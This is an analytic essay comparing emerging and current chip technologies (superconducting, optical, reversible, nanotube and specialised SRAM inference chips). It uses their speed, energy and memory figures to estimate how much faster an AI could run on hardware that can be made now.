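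Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide, suit low-power logic better. In 2019 a group at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, but it ran at least a thousand times slower than commercial silicon. In 2020 researchers at Peking University built a much smaller circuit, a ring of five nanotube inverters, that oscillated at just over 8 GHz. The signal goes round the ring twice per oscillation, so it took about 12 picoseconds to pass through each inverter, no faster than through a gate in a modern silicon chip.

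Supporters of nanotubes project a tenfold improvement in energy multiplied by delay. If a whole chip achieved that, its designers could make each step about 3.2 times faster with about a third of the energy, and the chip would give off the same heat. But about a third of nanotubes grow as metals, which never switch off. Manufacturers would have to remove nearly all the metallic ones and line up the remaining nanotubes.

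Two-dimensional semiconductors, such as molybdenum disulphide, are sheets a few atoms thick. Because they are so thin, a control terminal can shut off the current even in a very short transistor, so transistors could keep shrinking with little leakage. Electrons generally move more slowly in these materials than in silicon, so they could improve throughput and efficiency but would probably add little serial speed. In 2025 a team at Fudan University built a 32-bit processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors, which ran at one kilohertz. Nanotubes and two-dimensional materials both remain in research laboratories.

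### Superconducting logic

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. A superconducting circuit replaces the transistor with a Josephson junction, which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as two superconductors with a thin insulating layer between them. A small current crosses the junction with no voltage at all. When the current exceeds a critical value, the junction produces a brief voltage pulse, and quantum mechanics fixes its size:

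voltage × duration = *h*/2*e* ≈ 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds

where *h* is Planck's constant and *e* is the charge of an electron. A pulse of one millivolt therefore lasts about two picoseconds. Each pulse moves one quantum of magnetic flux, the smallest amount a superconducting loop can hold. In a simple circuit, a loop that holds a flux quantum stores a 1, and an empty loop stores a 0.

A pulse's energy is roughly the critical current times the flux quantum. Herr, Josephsen and Herr (2023), in *Superconducting Pulse Conserving Logic and Josephson-SRAM*, use a standard critical current of 100 microamps, which gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is 500 times less than the energy of a switch on the 2011 Intel chip. Such small pulses stand out from random thermal motion only because the circuit runs at about 4 K.

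Superconducting logic is an old idea, and progress has been slow. Herr and colleagues note that a superconducting counter ran at 100 GHz in 1982. But the best-known early type of superconducting logic needs a steady current of one amp for every 1,000 gates, so a million gates would need 1,000 amps. Its pulses also travel freely, which makes their timing hard to control. Newer circuits run on alternating current, which also acts as the clock, and engineers have built 8-bit and 16-bit processors this way.

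*A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (2019) cites a digital chip with 72,800 devices. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's factory has made circuits with about 800,000 junctions, but these were shift registers, which only pass bits along a line. By comparison, an H100 has 80 billion transistors.

### How much faster a 30 GHz clock would be

Herr and colleagues at imec designed a new type of superconducting logic for a 30 GHz clock. Each signal uses two wires, one for the value and one for its opposite, so a circuit can turn a 1 into a 0 by swapping the wires. This removes a delay that slowed earlier designs. In simulation, a circuit that adds three bits needs 70 junctions and passes on its carry in 5 picoseconds.

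A 30 GHz superconducting clock is about eight times as fast as the silicon example's clock, which has a 280-picosecond cycle, but a chain of dependent operations would run only about five times as fast, provided it didn't have to wait for memory. By Herr and colleagues' figures, a signal can pass through 12 gates in each superconducting cycle, or one gate every 2.8 picoseconds. In the silicon example, a signal passes through 20 gates per cycle, or one every 14 picoseconds.

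A low-energy variant, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, makes the opposite trade. Its alternating current gradually changes the circuit from having one stable state to having two, so the bit settles into place instead of jumping there. Herr and colleagues give its switching energy as 10⁻²⁰ joules at 1 GHz, a twentieth of the energy of an ordinary pulse, but add that it needs larger junctions to be as reliable, which cancels part of the saving.

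Speed is the bigger drawback. Herr and colleagues, who are promoting a rival design, say this variant allows only one level of gates per clock cycle. At 1 GHz, a signal would then take a nanosecond to pass each gate, about 70 times longer than in the silicon example. The most advanced demonstration they cite is a 4-bit processor core.

### The missing memory

A superconducting chip can hold much less data than a silicon one. A loop can hold a flux quantum only if its inductance times its current roughly equals that quantum. At 100 microamps, this requires an inductance of about 20 picohenries. An ordinary narrow wire provides about one picohenry per micrometre, so the loop needs about 20 micrometres of it, and memory cells have therefore been far larger than silicon ones.

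Imec's design uses narrower wires and a material with more inductance, niobium titanium nitride. Herr and colleagues project that it would hold 600 times as much memory in a given area as older superconducting designs. Even so, Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*, show how far it falls short of silicon:

| | Silicon, 5 nm node | Imec's superconducting design |
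|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 2 GHz | 30 GHz |
| Voltage | 0.7 V | about 1 mV |
| Switching devices per mm² | 170 million | 4 million |
| Area of one memory cell | 0.021 µm² | 1.86 µm² |
| Fast memory per cm² | about 450 MB | 4 MB |

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Storing it in this superconducting memory would require about 3.5 square metres of chip.

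Kundu and colleagues instead store the model in ordinary memory chips at 77 K and connect them to processors at 4 K. In their basic design, 64 processors share a link of 30 terabytes per second, or 0.47 terabytes per second each. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second. If reading the model takes most of the time needed to generate each token, as in Erdil's formula, the superconducting system would produce text about seven times more slowly than 64 H100s, despite its 30 GHz clock.

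Kundu and colleagues report better results, but with 34 times as much bandwidth. They project that, with 16 terabytes per second per processor, the system would train three GPT models 3.5 to 4.4 times faster than the same number of H100s. Most of the gain comes from moving data faster. They argue that the link can grow with the system, but a wider link uses more power and carries more heat into the cold part of the machine.

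The processor is also a projection. Imec has made and measured the wires, junctions and capacitors separately, but Kundu and colleagues use a model to estimate the performance of the finished system. They describe a die with 400,000 multiply-and-add units of about 8,000 junctions each, or 3.2 billion junctions in total. At their stated density, the die has room for only about 580 million. But the speed they claim, 2.45 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, needs only about 51,000 units, which would fit.

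### The energy balance after refrigeration

Herr and colleagues assume that the refrigerator uses 325 watts for each watt it removes at 4 K. Including that power, they project 69 operations per picojoule for the arithmetic circuits, compared with 3.1 for one of Google's TPUs, a 22-fold gain. At that efficiency, the die described by Kundu and colleagues would give off about a tenth of a watt from its arithmetic. Its clock would then be limited by the delay of the junctions rather than by heat.

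Other estimates of the gain are smaller. Kundu and colleagues write that superconducting circuits run at about 20 times the frequency with a hundredth of the on-chip power. If the same circuit did both, it would use 2,000 times less energy per cycle, but only about six times less once the energy for refrigeration is included. Herr and colleagues expect a gain of up to 100 times for a whole system, because superconducting wires lose little energy.

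Snowcap Compute, an American start-up, is trying to turn these designs into products. It claims its chips will deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of today's best, counting the power used for cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). Anna Herr and Quentin Herr worked on both imec studies and belong to Snowcap's founding team, so the claim doesn't independently support imec's projections. Snowcap planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later, but had announced no working chip by early October.

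The superconducting chips working in 2026 do much smaller jobs. Brookhaven National Laboratory and the company Great Sky ran a superconducting AI chip on measurements from a fusion experiment. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) reports that the chip kept up with a million samples per second and the team plans a neural network ten times larger for early 2027. SEEQC, which makes superconducting electronics, has used similar logic to control a quantum processor with five quantum bits. Both chips do work that benefits from being done in the cold or close to an experiment. An AI data centre would have to pay for refrigeration only to gain speed or efficiency.

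### Computing with light

Light can carry data without charging a wire. It travels about 7 centimetres per nanosecond in a silicon waveguide, a narrow channel that guides light across a chip, and loses little energy over such distances. Optical fibres already connect the machines in data centres. In 2025 Nvidia announced network switches that have the converters between light and electricity in the same package as the switch chip.

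Light can also multiply numbers. If the brightness of a beam represents a number, a filter that lets through 30 percent of the light multiplies that number by 0.3. A detector that collects several beams adds the results. A grid with 64 inputs and 64 outputs can do 4,096 multiplications in a single pass, and light crosses a one-centimetre grid in about 140 picoseconds.

The numbers, however, start and finish in electronic memory. If converting each number to light takes one picojoule and converting each result back takes another, the conversions for the 64 by 64 grid use 128 picojoules, or about 0.03 per multiplication. An H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition, so the grid looks far more efficient. But each conversion takes time, often longer than light needs to cross the chip. A neural network has many layers and usually needs an electronic step between them,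 so the conversions delay a single chain again at every layer.

Higher precision also takes more energy. Light arrives as separate photons, and the random variation in a count of *n* photons is about √*n*, so a detector needs roughly 4ᵇ photons to tell apart 2ᵇ levels of brightness. At 8 bits this is about 65,000 photons, or 0.008 picojoules of infrared light per result. At 16 bits it is about 4 billion photons, or 550 picojoules. Each result combines 64 multiplications, so 16-bit precision takes about 8.6 picojoules per multiplication, six times what the H100 uses.

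A computer that used only light for its signals would avoid the conversions, but it would need a small optical switch in which one beam controls another. Two beams normally pass straight through each other. One can affect the other only by changing a material they both pass through, and this effect is weak. Engineers strengthen it by trapping light in a tiny cavity, but the longer the cavity holds the light, the slower the switch becomes.

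In 2010 researchers at the Japanese company NTT built an optical switch that used less than 10⁻¹⁵ joules and took 20 to 35 picoseconds. It still used several times as much energy as a transistor switch on the 2011 Intel chip, and it was slower than a modern silicon gate. It also has to be larger than a transistor, because infrared light in silicon has a wavelength of about 440 nanometres, while transistors sit about 48 nanometres apart. A useful logic switch must also produce an output strong enough to control several others, which most optical switches can't do.

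Working optical processors are therefore hybrids. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described one with 128-by-128 optical grids surrounded by electronic chips. By Lightmatter's figures, it performed about 65 trillion operations per second on nearly 80 watts, or about 0.8 × 10¹² per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule at 16 bits. In 2026 light is a practical way to move data between AI chips, but there is still no optical replacement for the transistor.

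### Saving energy by switching slowly

Reversible computing keeps the silicon transistor and changes how it charges the circuit. An ordinary gate connects an uncharged wire directly to the full supply voltage. An adiabatic gate raises the voltage gradually, so the voltage across the transistor's resistance stays small. If the resistance is *R*, the capacitance is *C*, and charging takes a time *τ* much longer than *RC*, then

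energy lost ≈ (*RC*/*τ*) × *CV*²

Charging over a time of 10*RC* loses 0.1*CV*², a fifth of the usual ½*CV*², and charging over 100*RC* loses a fiftieth. The power supply swings the voltage up and down like a pendulum. The circuit computes as the voltage rises, then undoes the computation as the voltage falls just as gradually, returning the remaining energy to the supply.

This works only if the logic is reversible. To recover the charge from a wire gradually, the circuit must start with its supply at the same voltage as the wire, so it needs a record of whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0. If it has already overwritten that record, the voltages may not match. Charge then rushes across when the transistor turns on, and the energy becomes heat.

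Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts a chip's energy use by a factor of four. That is correct for the chip's power, because each step uses half as much energy and there are half as many steps per second. The table shows what happens when a designer slows the clock and adds copies of the circuit, with every figure relative to the first row.

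| Copies | Clock | Energy per step | Total power | Throughput | Time for one chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With adiabatic circuits, a hundred copies running at a tenth of the speed do ten times as much work for the same power, but each chain of reasoning takes ten times as long. A similar trade is possible with ordinary chips only until their voltage can't go any lower. Adiabatic circuits can keep saving energy as they slow down beyond that point, until leakage accounts for half the power.

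Purely reversible computations also generally need more steps or more memory than ordinary ones, according to DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*.

### The case for reversible chips

Michael Frank worked on reversible chips at MIT in the 1990s. He later abandoned the subject because ordinary chips were improving exponentially and few people saw a need for alternatives (Quanta Magazine, 2025). He argues that this has changed. Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, report that semiconductor industry roadmaps project only about a twofold gain in the energy efficiency of logic gates over the next dozen years. They attribute the small gain to the voltage a transistor needs to switch reliably, which further shrinking doesn't reduce.

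Frank now works for Vaire, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion that conventional chips have little room left to improve. But the twofold figure comes from public roadmaps, and Frank and Edwards (2023) gave it in a talk, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, when Frank was still at Sandia National Laboratories, before Vaire hired him. The figure is compatible with the estimate by Ho and colleagues that silicon could become about 200 times more efficient, because their estimate is a limit for whole arithmetic circuits, while the twofold figure is a forecast for individual gates.

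According to the 2023 talk, the roadmap's transistors could be dense and fast enough by 2037 for 14.6 times as much throughput per unit area. But gates would be only twice as efficient, so a chip running at that full throughput would give off about seven times as much heat. If cooling didn't improve, a core that ran at 3.18 GHz would have to slow to 440 MHz, or large parts of the chip would have to stay idle.

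In the same talk, Frank and Edwards used a preliminary model to calculate that adiabatic switching could give about 100 times the throughput of the best conventional circuits for the same power, or 400 times if both used the same voltage. The model left out the extra circuits and steps that reversible logic needs. The gains were largest at around 0.01 watts per die, far below the 700 watts of an H100, because a die that uses so little power has to switch slowly. Such chips would make sense in tall stacks, where each layer can give off only a little heat.

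### Vaire's test chip

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, is much further from these limits. It used about 30 percent less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip was made at the 22-nanometre node and ran at 500 MHz. A conventional circuit would have used 1.77 times as much energy for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 times as much for an adder. The adder's saving is therefore 29 percent, which matches the Science News report.

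Simulations had predicted a factor of two. That may be why Vaire said in May 2025 that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Nobody had independently verified that claim when Kahn (2025) reported it in *Fortune*. Boing Boing (2025) reports that Earley has also spoken of a 4,000-fold improvement within 10 to 15 years. Going from a factor of 1.41 to 4,000 would require recovering almost all the energy in both the logic and the power supply.

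Earley told eeNews Europe that Ice River's logic was deliberately limited to simple circuits, shift registers and adders, because Vaire had put most of its effort into the power supply, and that a second chip would focus on logic. Vaire's list of news articles, which runs to September 2026, includes no newer chip.

Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops and has worked with Frank on reversible computing, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University said that adiabatic computing is slow, and that adding more chips to make up for it raises the cost.

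### Earley's bound

Before Vaire released its chip, Earley (2020) worked out in *Engines of Parsimony* how much reversible computing could gain in a machine of any size. Earley asked how many operations per second a computer of a given shape can sustain when all its heat must leave through its outer surface. Fins and folds don't raise this limit, because the heat must still pass through the smooth surface that encloses them.

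An ordinary computer gives off at least a fixed amount of heat per operation. The heat it can shed grows with its surface area, so the rate at which it can compute does as well. In a large enough machine, only as much hardware as would fill an outer shell can compute at once, and the rest can do little more than store data.

In a reversible computer, the heat per operation falls in proportion to speed. Let the machine have a volume *V* full of identical parts, each running at a rate *f*. The argument then takes three steps:

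1. Each part gives off heat in proportion to *f*², because both its operations per second and the heat from each one grow with *f*.
2. The total heat is proportional to *Vf*² and can't exceed what the surface sheds, so the highest possible *f* is proportional to √(*A*/*V*).
3. The total rate is *V* times *f*, which is proportional to √(*AV*).

Earley proves that no reversible machine, quantum or classical, can beat this scaling at a temperature above absolute zero. A machine with no friction could in principle compute at a rate proportional to its full volume. One such proposal uses billiard balls that collide on a perfect table. But Earley cites Charles Bennett's calculation that even the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions.

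The bound concerns throughput, but the same calculation also gives serial speed. If a spherical computer becomes ten times wider, its surface grows 100-fold and its volume 1,000-fold. An ordinary machine can then do 100 times as many operations per second, and a reversible one about 316 times as many. But each part of the larger reversible machine runs at about 32 percent of the speed of parts in the smaller one, so a single chain of steps takes about three times as long.

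## How much faster could an AI run on chips that can be made now?

Superconducting, optical and reversible chips can't yet run a large AI, so for now a faster AI needs faster silicon chips. Newer transistors and better cooling could roughly double an AI chip's clock speed. Storing a language model closer to the chip's arithmetic circuits can sometimes speed it up more than that, because clock speed often isn't what limits how fast the model runs.

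### Ten years of clock speeds

The peak clocks that makers publish for their AI chips have risen slowly:

| Chip | Year | Peak clock |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU (first version) | 2015 | 0.7 GHz |
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 1.48 GHz |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 1.53 GHz |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 1.41 GHz |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.83 GHz |
| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | 1.75 GHz |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2.4 GHz |
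| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 2.4 GHz |

The clock speed of Nvidia's chips rose 24 percent in the six years to the H100, although the A100 had a lower clock speed than the chip before it. The clock speed of Google's chips rose more, mainly because the first TPU ran at less than half the clock speed of the GPUs of its time.

The newest transistors could run somewhat faster. TSMC (2025) expects its A14 process, planned for production in 2028, to be up to 15 percent faster than N2, its 2-nanometre process, at the same power, or to use up to 30 percent less power. N2 went into production in late 2025. TSMC (2026) says the version of N2 for cars is 15 to 20 percent faster than the 3-nanometre version. Refinements within a node add less. N2U, a revised N2 due in 2028, is 3 to 4 percent faster or uses 8 to 10 percent less power.

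These figures are a manufacturer's promises, but they agree with the cube rule. If a chip needs 30 percent less power, its designer can raise the power by a factor of 1.43, back to the old level. The cube root of 1.43 is about 1.13, so the clock can run 13 percent faster. For N2U, the same calculation gives a gain of about 3 to 3.6 percent.

At a typical gain of 12 percent per node, five nodes would make a chip 1.12⁵, or about 1.76, times as fast at the same power. But N2 and A14 are about three years apart, and five steps at that pace would take until about 2040. Moving a 5-nanometre design such as the H100 to N2 today crosses only two nodes, which would make it about 1.25 times as fast.

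Designers may not use even that for speed. AMD moved its arithmetic circuits from a 3-nanometre process to a 2-nanometre one between the MI355X and the MI455X without raising the peak clock.

### Where the extra throughput came from

Throughput grew far faster than clock speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts growth in performance per chip at about 1.6 times a year since 2015, which compounds to a factor of about 110 over ten years. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* counts only 16-bit arithmetic and finds growth of 36 percent a year, or about 22 times in ten years. Most of the remaining factor of five came from lower precision and tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

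Nvidia's specifications allow a finer breakdown. In this table, the gain in throughput is the product of the three rows below it.

| | P100 to H100 (2016–2022) | H100 to Blackwell Ultra (2022–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughput | 47 times | 2.5 times |
| Clock | 1.24 times | little change |
| Transistors | 5.2 times | 2.6 times |
| Work per transistor per cycle | 7.2 times | about the same |
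| Power | 2.3 times | 2 times |
| 16-bit FLOPs per joule | 20 times | 1.3 times |

Between 2016 and 2022, the largest gain came from tensor cores, which do much more arithmetic with the same number of transistors. Nvidia can't repeat that step. Blackwell Ultra does 2.5 times as much 16-bit work as the H100 mainly because it has two large dies instead of one, and it uses twice the power.

The newer chip looks much better at low precision. Its 4-bit rate is over seven times the H100's 8-bit rate, and 8 bits is the lowest precision for which the H100 has fast circuits. Epoch AI doubts that gains from lower precision can continue, because number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can shrink little further, if at all.

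Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra product, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, in 2025 dollars, and has about 200 times the performance. An AI company therefore gets far more computation for its money than it did in 2016, but a single chain of dependent steps has sped up only through faster clocks and better circuit design.

### Why memory often sets the pace

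To write one token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Most AI chips keep the weights in separate memory chips next to the processor. For a single user on one chip, Erdil's formula therefore reduces to

time per token ≥ bytes of weights read / memory bandwidth

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights for each token takes 21 milliseconds, which limits the chip to 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time, and doubling their clock speed would barely speed up the model.

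Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter model. But its memory bandwidth is only 1.43 times the H100's, so the speed limit for one user rises from 48 to 69 tokens per second. The rest of the throughput gain probably comes from the larger memory, which has room for more users at a time.

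Bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic throughput. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that bandwidth doubled about every four years, while 16-bit throughput doubled every 2.3 years.

In batching, a chip serves many users together by reading each weight once and applying it to everyone's next token. In the 70-gigabyte example, about 300 users could share each read before the arithmetic took as long as the reading, if the memory also had room for their conversations. Total output would rise almost 300-fold, but each user would still get at most 48 tokens per second.

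In practice, larger batches also slow down each user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which report independent tests by the chip research firm, describe one system where raising each user's speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the total output per GPU to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

Sparse models ease the limit because they use only some of their weights for each token, so the chip has less to read. For GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, the chip reads about 42 gigabytes of weights per token at 8 bits instead of 744. Batching helps such a model less when batches are small, because different users need different weights.

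Splitting a model over several chips lets them read different parts of it at the same time. Eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, which would allow about 1,500 tokens per second for GLM-5 at 8 bits, or 3,000 at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis measured much lower speeds. On short prompts, the best result from conventional software was 256 tokens per second, at 4 bits. A specialised program called TileRT reached 494 at 8 bits on eight B200s, about a third of what the memory bandwidth would allow, and 340 on longer prompts.

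Most of the missing speed is lost to delays. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and each has to start, wait for the others and write its results back to memory. According to SemiAnalysis, the wait before the first byte arrives from memory has also not improved over recent GPU generations, even though bandwidth has doubled or tripled with each one.

TileRT compiles the whole model into one program that stays on the GPU, so intermediate results rarely go out to memory. This nearly doubled the speed for a single user on chips that companies already owned. But the eight GPUs can serve only one request at a time, and engineers have to redo much of the work for each new model design.

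A faster clock would shorten some of these delays, such as the time circuits on the chip take to pass results to each other, but not the wait for outside memory. The gain in tokens per second would therefore be smaller than the gain in clock speed.

### Chips that keep the model inside

A more drastic remedy is to store the weights on the processor itself, in a fast memory called SRAM. Cerebras makes each of its processors from an entire silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes in SRAM and reads them at 21 petabytes per second, over 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Groq, whose design Nvidia now also sells, spreads a model over many smaller chips with SRAM. The start-up Taalas goes further and builds the weights of one model into the circuits.

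The table gives speeds for a single user. Some come from the makers' own tests, so the last column shows who measured or reported each one.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Nvidia B200s with TileRT | GLM-5, 744 billion parameters, sparse | 340–494 | SemiAnalysis |
| Cerebras, WSE-3 | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion, sparse | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
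| Nvidia B200 system | GPT-OSS-120B, sparse | 1,000 | Nvidia |
| Cerebras CS-4 | GPT-OSS-120B, sparse | over 4,400 | Cerebras |
| Groq | Llama 3.1 8B | about 600 | A Taalas contractor |
| Cerebras, WSE-3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,833 | A user of the public demo |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | over 17,000 | Taalas |

The result for Kimi K2.6 is the most useful because the model is very large and an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, measured the speed. It found that Cerebras ran the model 6.7 times faster than the fastest GPU-based cloud service, according to *Cerebras запустила трильйонну AI-модель Kimi K2.6 із частотою 1000 токенів на секунду*, a Ukrainian news report from Компьютерное Обозрение.

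That speed takes a lot of silicon. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, so Cerebras needs at least 12 wafers to hold them. Together, 12 wafers have about the same area as 680 H100s and use roughly 280 kilowatts, based on the 23 kilowatts Cerebras gives for a WSE-3 system. The wafers can serve many users, but an operator needs all 12 to give even one user that speed.

Cerebras (2026) claims a bigger lead for the CS-4, a rack with three new wafers, saying it runs GPT-OSS-120B at up to 30 times the speed of GPUs. That lead depends heavily on which GPU system is used for comparison. NVIDIA reports 1,000 tokens per second per user for the same model on its B200, which would make the CS-4 only about 4.4 times faster. This ratio is rough because the two companies ran separate tests.

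The largest commercial models run on these wafers too. In August 2026 Cerebras began serving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). Er, who writes for Cerebras, calls this 11 times faster than Anthropic's Fable 5. But Fable 5 is a different model of unknown size, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the chip.

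There is a longer record for small models. The programmer Simon Willison tried Cerebras's public demo in 2024, and *Cerebras Inference* (Willison 2024) reports 1,833 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B, slightly more than the company advertised. Cerebras advertised 450 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter version at the time, and two months later it raised that to 2,100 on the same wafers by improving its software.

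Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, reports that Groq's newest system runs Google's Gemma 4 31B at up to 3,431 tokens per second. That is a peak figure, and independent tests would be more convincing. Groq's approach also uses a lot of silicon. Each of its first chips held 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model would fill more than 300 of them.

Taalas reports by far the highest speed, over 17,000 tokens per second for each user of Llama 3.1 8B. A single H100 reading the same model at 8 bits couldn't exceed about 420 tokens per second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as Cerebras's and uses a tenth of the power. The whole server uses 2.5 kilowatts.

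The chip achieves this partly by storing each weight in only 3 to 6 bits. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that this clearly makes the model's answers worse, even though its author has worked for Taalas as a contractor. A buyer also can't load a different model. Small add-on sets of weights can adjust the built-in model, but a new version needs a new chip. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would take 125 chips, each nearly as large as a chipmaking machine can print.

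Cerebras's wafer is already full, so adding memory would leave room for fewer arithmetic circuits (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). The company plans to stack ordinary memory on top of the wafer, but only in the CS-6, two generations from now.

### How Cerebras doubled its speed without a new node

The wafer in the CS-4 has the same number of transistors and cores as the old one, and TSMC still makes it at the 5-nanometre node, but its arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth have both doubled. Doubling the clock speed would have this effect. ServerNews' *Cerebras представила ИИ-стойки CS-4 с тремя разогнанными царь-ускорителями WSE-3 Turbo* (2026), a Russian news report, calls the wafers overclocked.

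The power figures fit that explanation. 快科技's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 125 to 135 kilowatts for the rack, or 42 to 45 per wafer, nearly twice the old wafer's 23. If Cerebras had needed a higher voltage, the cube rule would have required eight times the power. So the old wafer may have been able to run at a faster clock without a higher voltage, and lacked only the power supply and cooling to do so. In the new rack, the power converters sit about half a millimetre from the processor, versus about 50 on a conventional GPU board.

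A wafer that uses 45 kilowatts gives off about 97 watts per square centimetre, slightly more than an H100, while the old wafer gave off about 50. Cerebras therefore seems to have only caught up with the power density of GPUs, and doubling it again would be much harder. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, has nevertheless promised systems four times as fast by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *Cerebras launches new server chip, system designed to speed AI chatbots* (2026).

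### Is a factor of 2 to 5 realistic?

We can use these figures to check the 2- to 5-fold gain in serial speed that Turchin expects for a young AI. The table starts with clock speed alone, and its cooling gains come from the cube rule.

| Change | Clock gain | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Two nodes, from 5 nm to 2 nm | 1.25 times | Now |
| TSMC's direct liquid cooling | 1.4 times | Tested in 2025 |
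| Both of these | 1.8 times | Within a few years |
| A design like a desktop processor's, 6 GHz instead of 2.4 | 2.5 times | Now, with far less throughput |
| Cooling at 1,700 W/cm² | 2.7 times | Never shown on a processor |
| The desktop-style design and five more nodes | 4.4 times | About 2040 |
| Cooling at 1,700 W/cm² and five more nodes | 4.8 times | About 2040 at the earliest |

With existing factories, a fair estimate of the speedup is 1.25 to 2.5 times. An operator willing to give up most of a chip's throughput could reach a factor of 2, but anything close to 5 depends on future process nodes, untested cooling or both. Neither is likely to be available in the early stages of an AI's development, when Turchin expects the gain.

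A desktop-style design would speed up a chain of dependent steps by the full factor of 2.5, because a desktop processor has a faster clock than a GPU and both need about four cycles for a multiplication and addition. The deeper pipelines of the 1990s did not give such chains the full gain from their faster clocks.

The gains from that design and from extreme cooling don't multiply, because a desktop processor at 6 GHz is already close to the limit of its transistors and wires. The record with liquid helium is only 53 percent faster. Combining that record with five more process nodes would give about 6.7 times the clock speed of an AMD accelerator, which is above Turchin's range, but only for one core running for a few seconds in a bath of helium. The 2.7-fold gain from cooling is also optimistic, because it needs voltages that would wear out today's smallest transistors.

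Only the new nodes make the transistor itself faster. Cooling lets a designer drive the same transistor harder, and a desktop-style design sends signals through fewer transistors in each cycle. If Turchin's range refers only to faster elementary devices, it is too high, because two nodes make transistors 1.25 times as fast and five make them 1.76 times as fast. Even at TSMC's figure of up to 15 percent per node, five nodes would only just double the speed.

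Specialised chips can run a language model faster for a single user than GPUs can, because they avoid the wait for outside memory. On Kimi K2.6, Cerebras was 6.7 times as fast as the fastest GPU service, which suggests that Turchin's range is too low. But the GPU services probably weren't tuned for a single user. If software like TileRT could double their speed on this model too, the lead would shrink to about 3.5 times. Together with the 4.4 times lead on GPT-OSS-120B, that would put the advantage over well-tuned GPUs within Turchin's range.

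Moving Cerebras's wafer from 5 nanometres to 2 might multiply the speed by another 1.25, for a total speedup of about 4.4 to 5.5 times. This assumes that the delays on the wafer shrink along with the clock cycle, which the wires may prevent.

Taalas's chip exceeds the range by a wide margin. TSMC makes it at 6 nanometres, an older node than any other chip in the comparison uses, except perhaps Groq's, so its speed comes entirely from its design. But a self-improving AI would gain little from a chip with its weights fixed in the hardware, because every improvement that changed most of them would make the chip obsolete.

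For language models, Turchin's factor for accelerators overlaps with his factor for serial speed, so the gain from a Cerebras wafer should be counted under only one of them.

Generating text faster also doesn't speed up everything an AI does. Suppose a programming assistant spends 90 percent of its time writing tokens and 10 percent waiting for other programs to run its code. If it writes tokens 6.7 times faster, Amdahl's law gives a total speed-up of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/6.7), or about 4.3 times. If it instead spends half its time waiting, the total speed-up is only 1.7 times.

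### When electricity is the limit

An AI company that can't get more electricity can't raise its throughput by buying more chips of the same kind. A data centre's throughput is its power multiplied by the number of operations it does per joule. At the H100's efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs per joule, 100 megawatts of chips could do at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs per second. Chips twice as efficient would double that on the same grid connection.

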